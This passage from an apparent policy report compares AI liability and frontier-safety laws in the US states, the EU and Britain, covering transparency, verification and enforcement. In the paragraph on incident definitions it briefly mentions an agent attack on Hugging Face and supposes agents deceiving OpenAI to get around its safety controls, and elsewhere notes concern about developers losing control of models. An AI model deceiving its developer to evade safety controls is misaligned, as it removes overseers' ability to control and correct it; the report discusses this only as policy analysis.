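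| RISE Act | Developers that want protection from lawsuits | Known limitations | Demand side | Bill |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Adequate warnings | Supply side | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | Nothing directly, but customers could read published frameworks | Supply side | Bill |
| British approach | Mostly deployers, through existing regulators | Nothing specific to AI | Depends on the industry | In use |

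The laws on catastrophic risk all bind developers, and they have become more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on discrimination and other everyday harms, where Europe has postponed its rules and Colorado has weakened its own.

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) warns against relying on developers alone, arguing that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models. The three state laws do little about risks in those industries, since an insurer could comply with all three by doing nothing.

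### Early evidence on how the laws work

Nobody has yet shown that any of these laws makes AI safer. SB 53, the oldest of the American frontier laws, has been in force for less than a year. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, since AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a judgement about the laws' design rather than their measured results.

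*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats SB 53 as an experiment that should produce evidence for later laws. Developers hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report advises California to improve independent testing and make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

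Verification is the weakest part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so California has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The organisation campaigns for stricter rules, but California's decision to keep audits voluntary supports its criticism.

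The definition of a reportable incident may also be too narrow. According to National Law Review, a developer's loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a company's computers, so it might not have qualified on that ground. It could have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its safety controls, or if the harm had been large enough to count as a catastrophe.

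There is better evidence that laws change what developers write. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states, according to Mondaq. OpenAI supported the law, so it may have been willing to publish the framework anyway. The framework also doesn't show whether the company spends more on safety than before.

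In Europe, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Uuk told Jahangir that, about three weeks later, the Commission sent requests for information to companies reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the enforcement and said that companies aren't doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. A request for information can reveal test results that no customer would see, though it doesn't show that a company has broken the law.

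Colorado has set aside $46,190 for the first financial year of its new law and expects to need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure rules, so most violations may go unnoticed unless consumers complain. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought against developers and how many against deployers.
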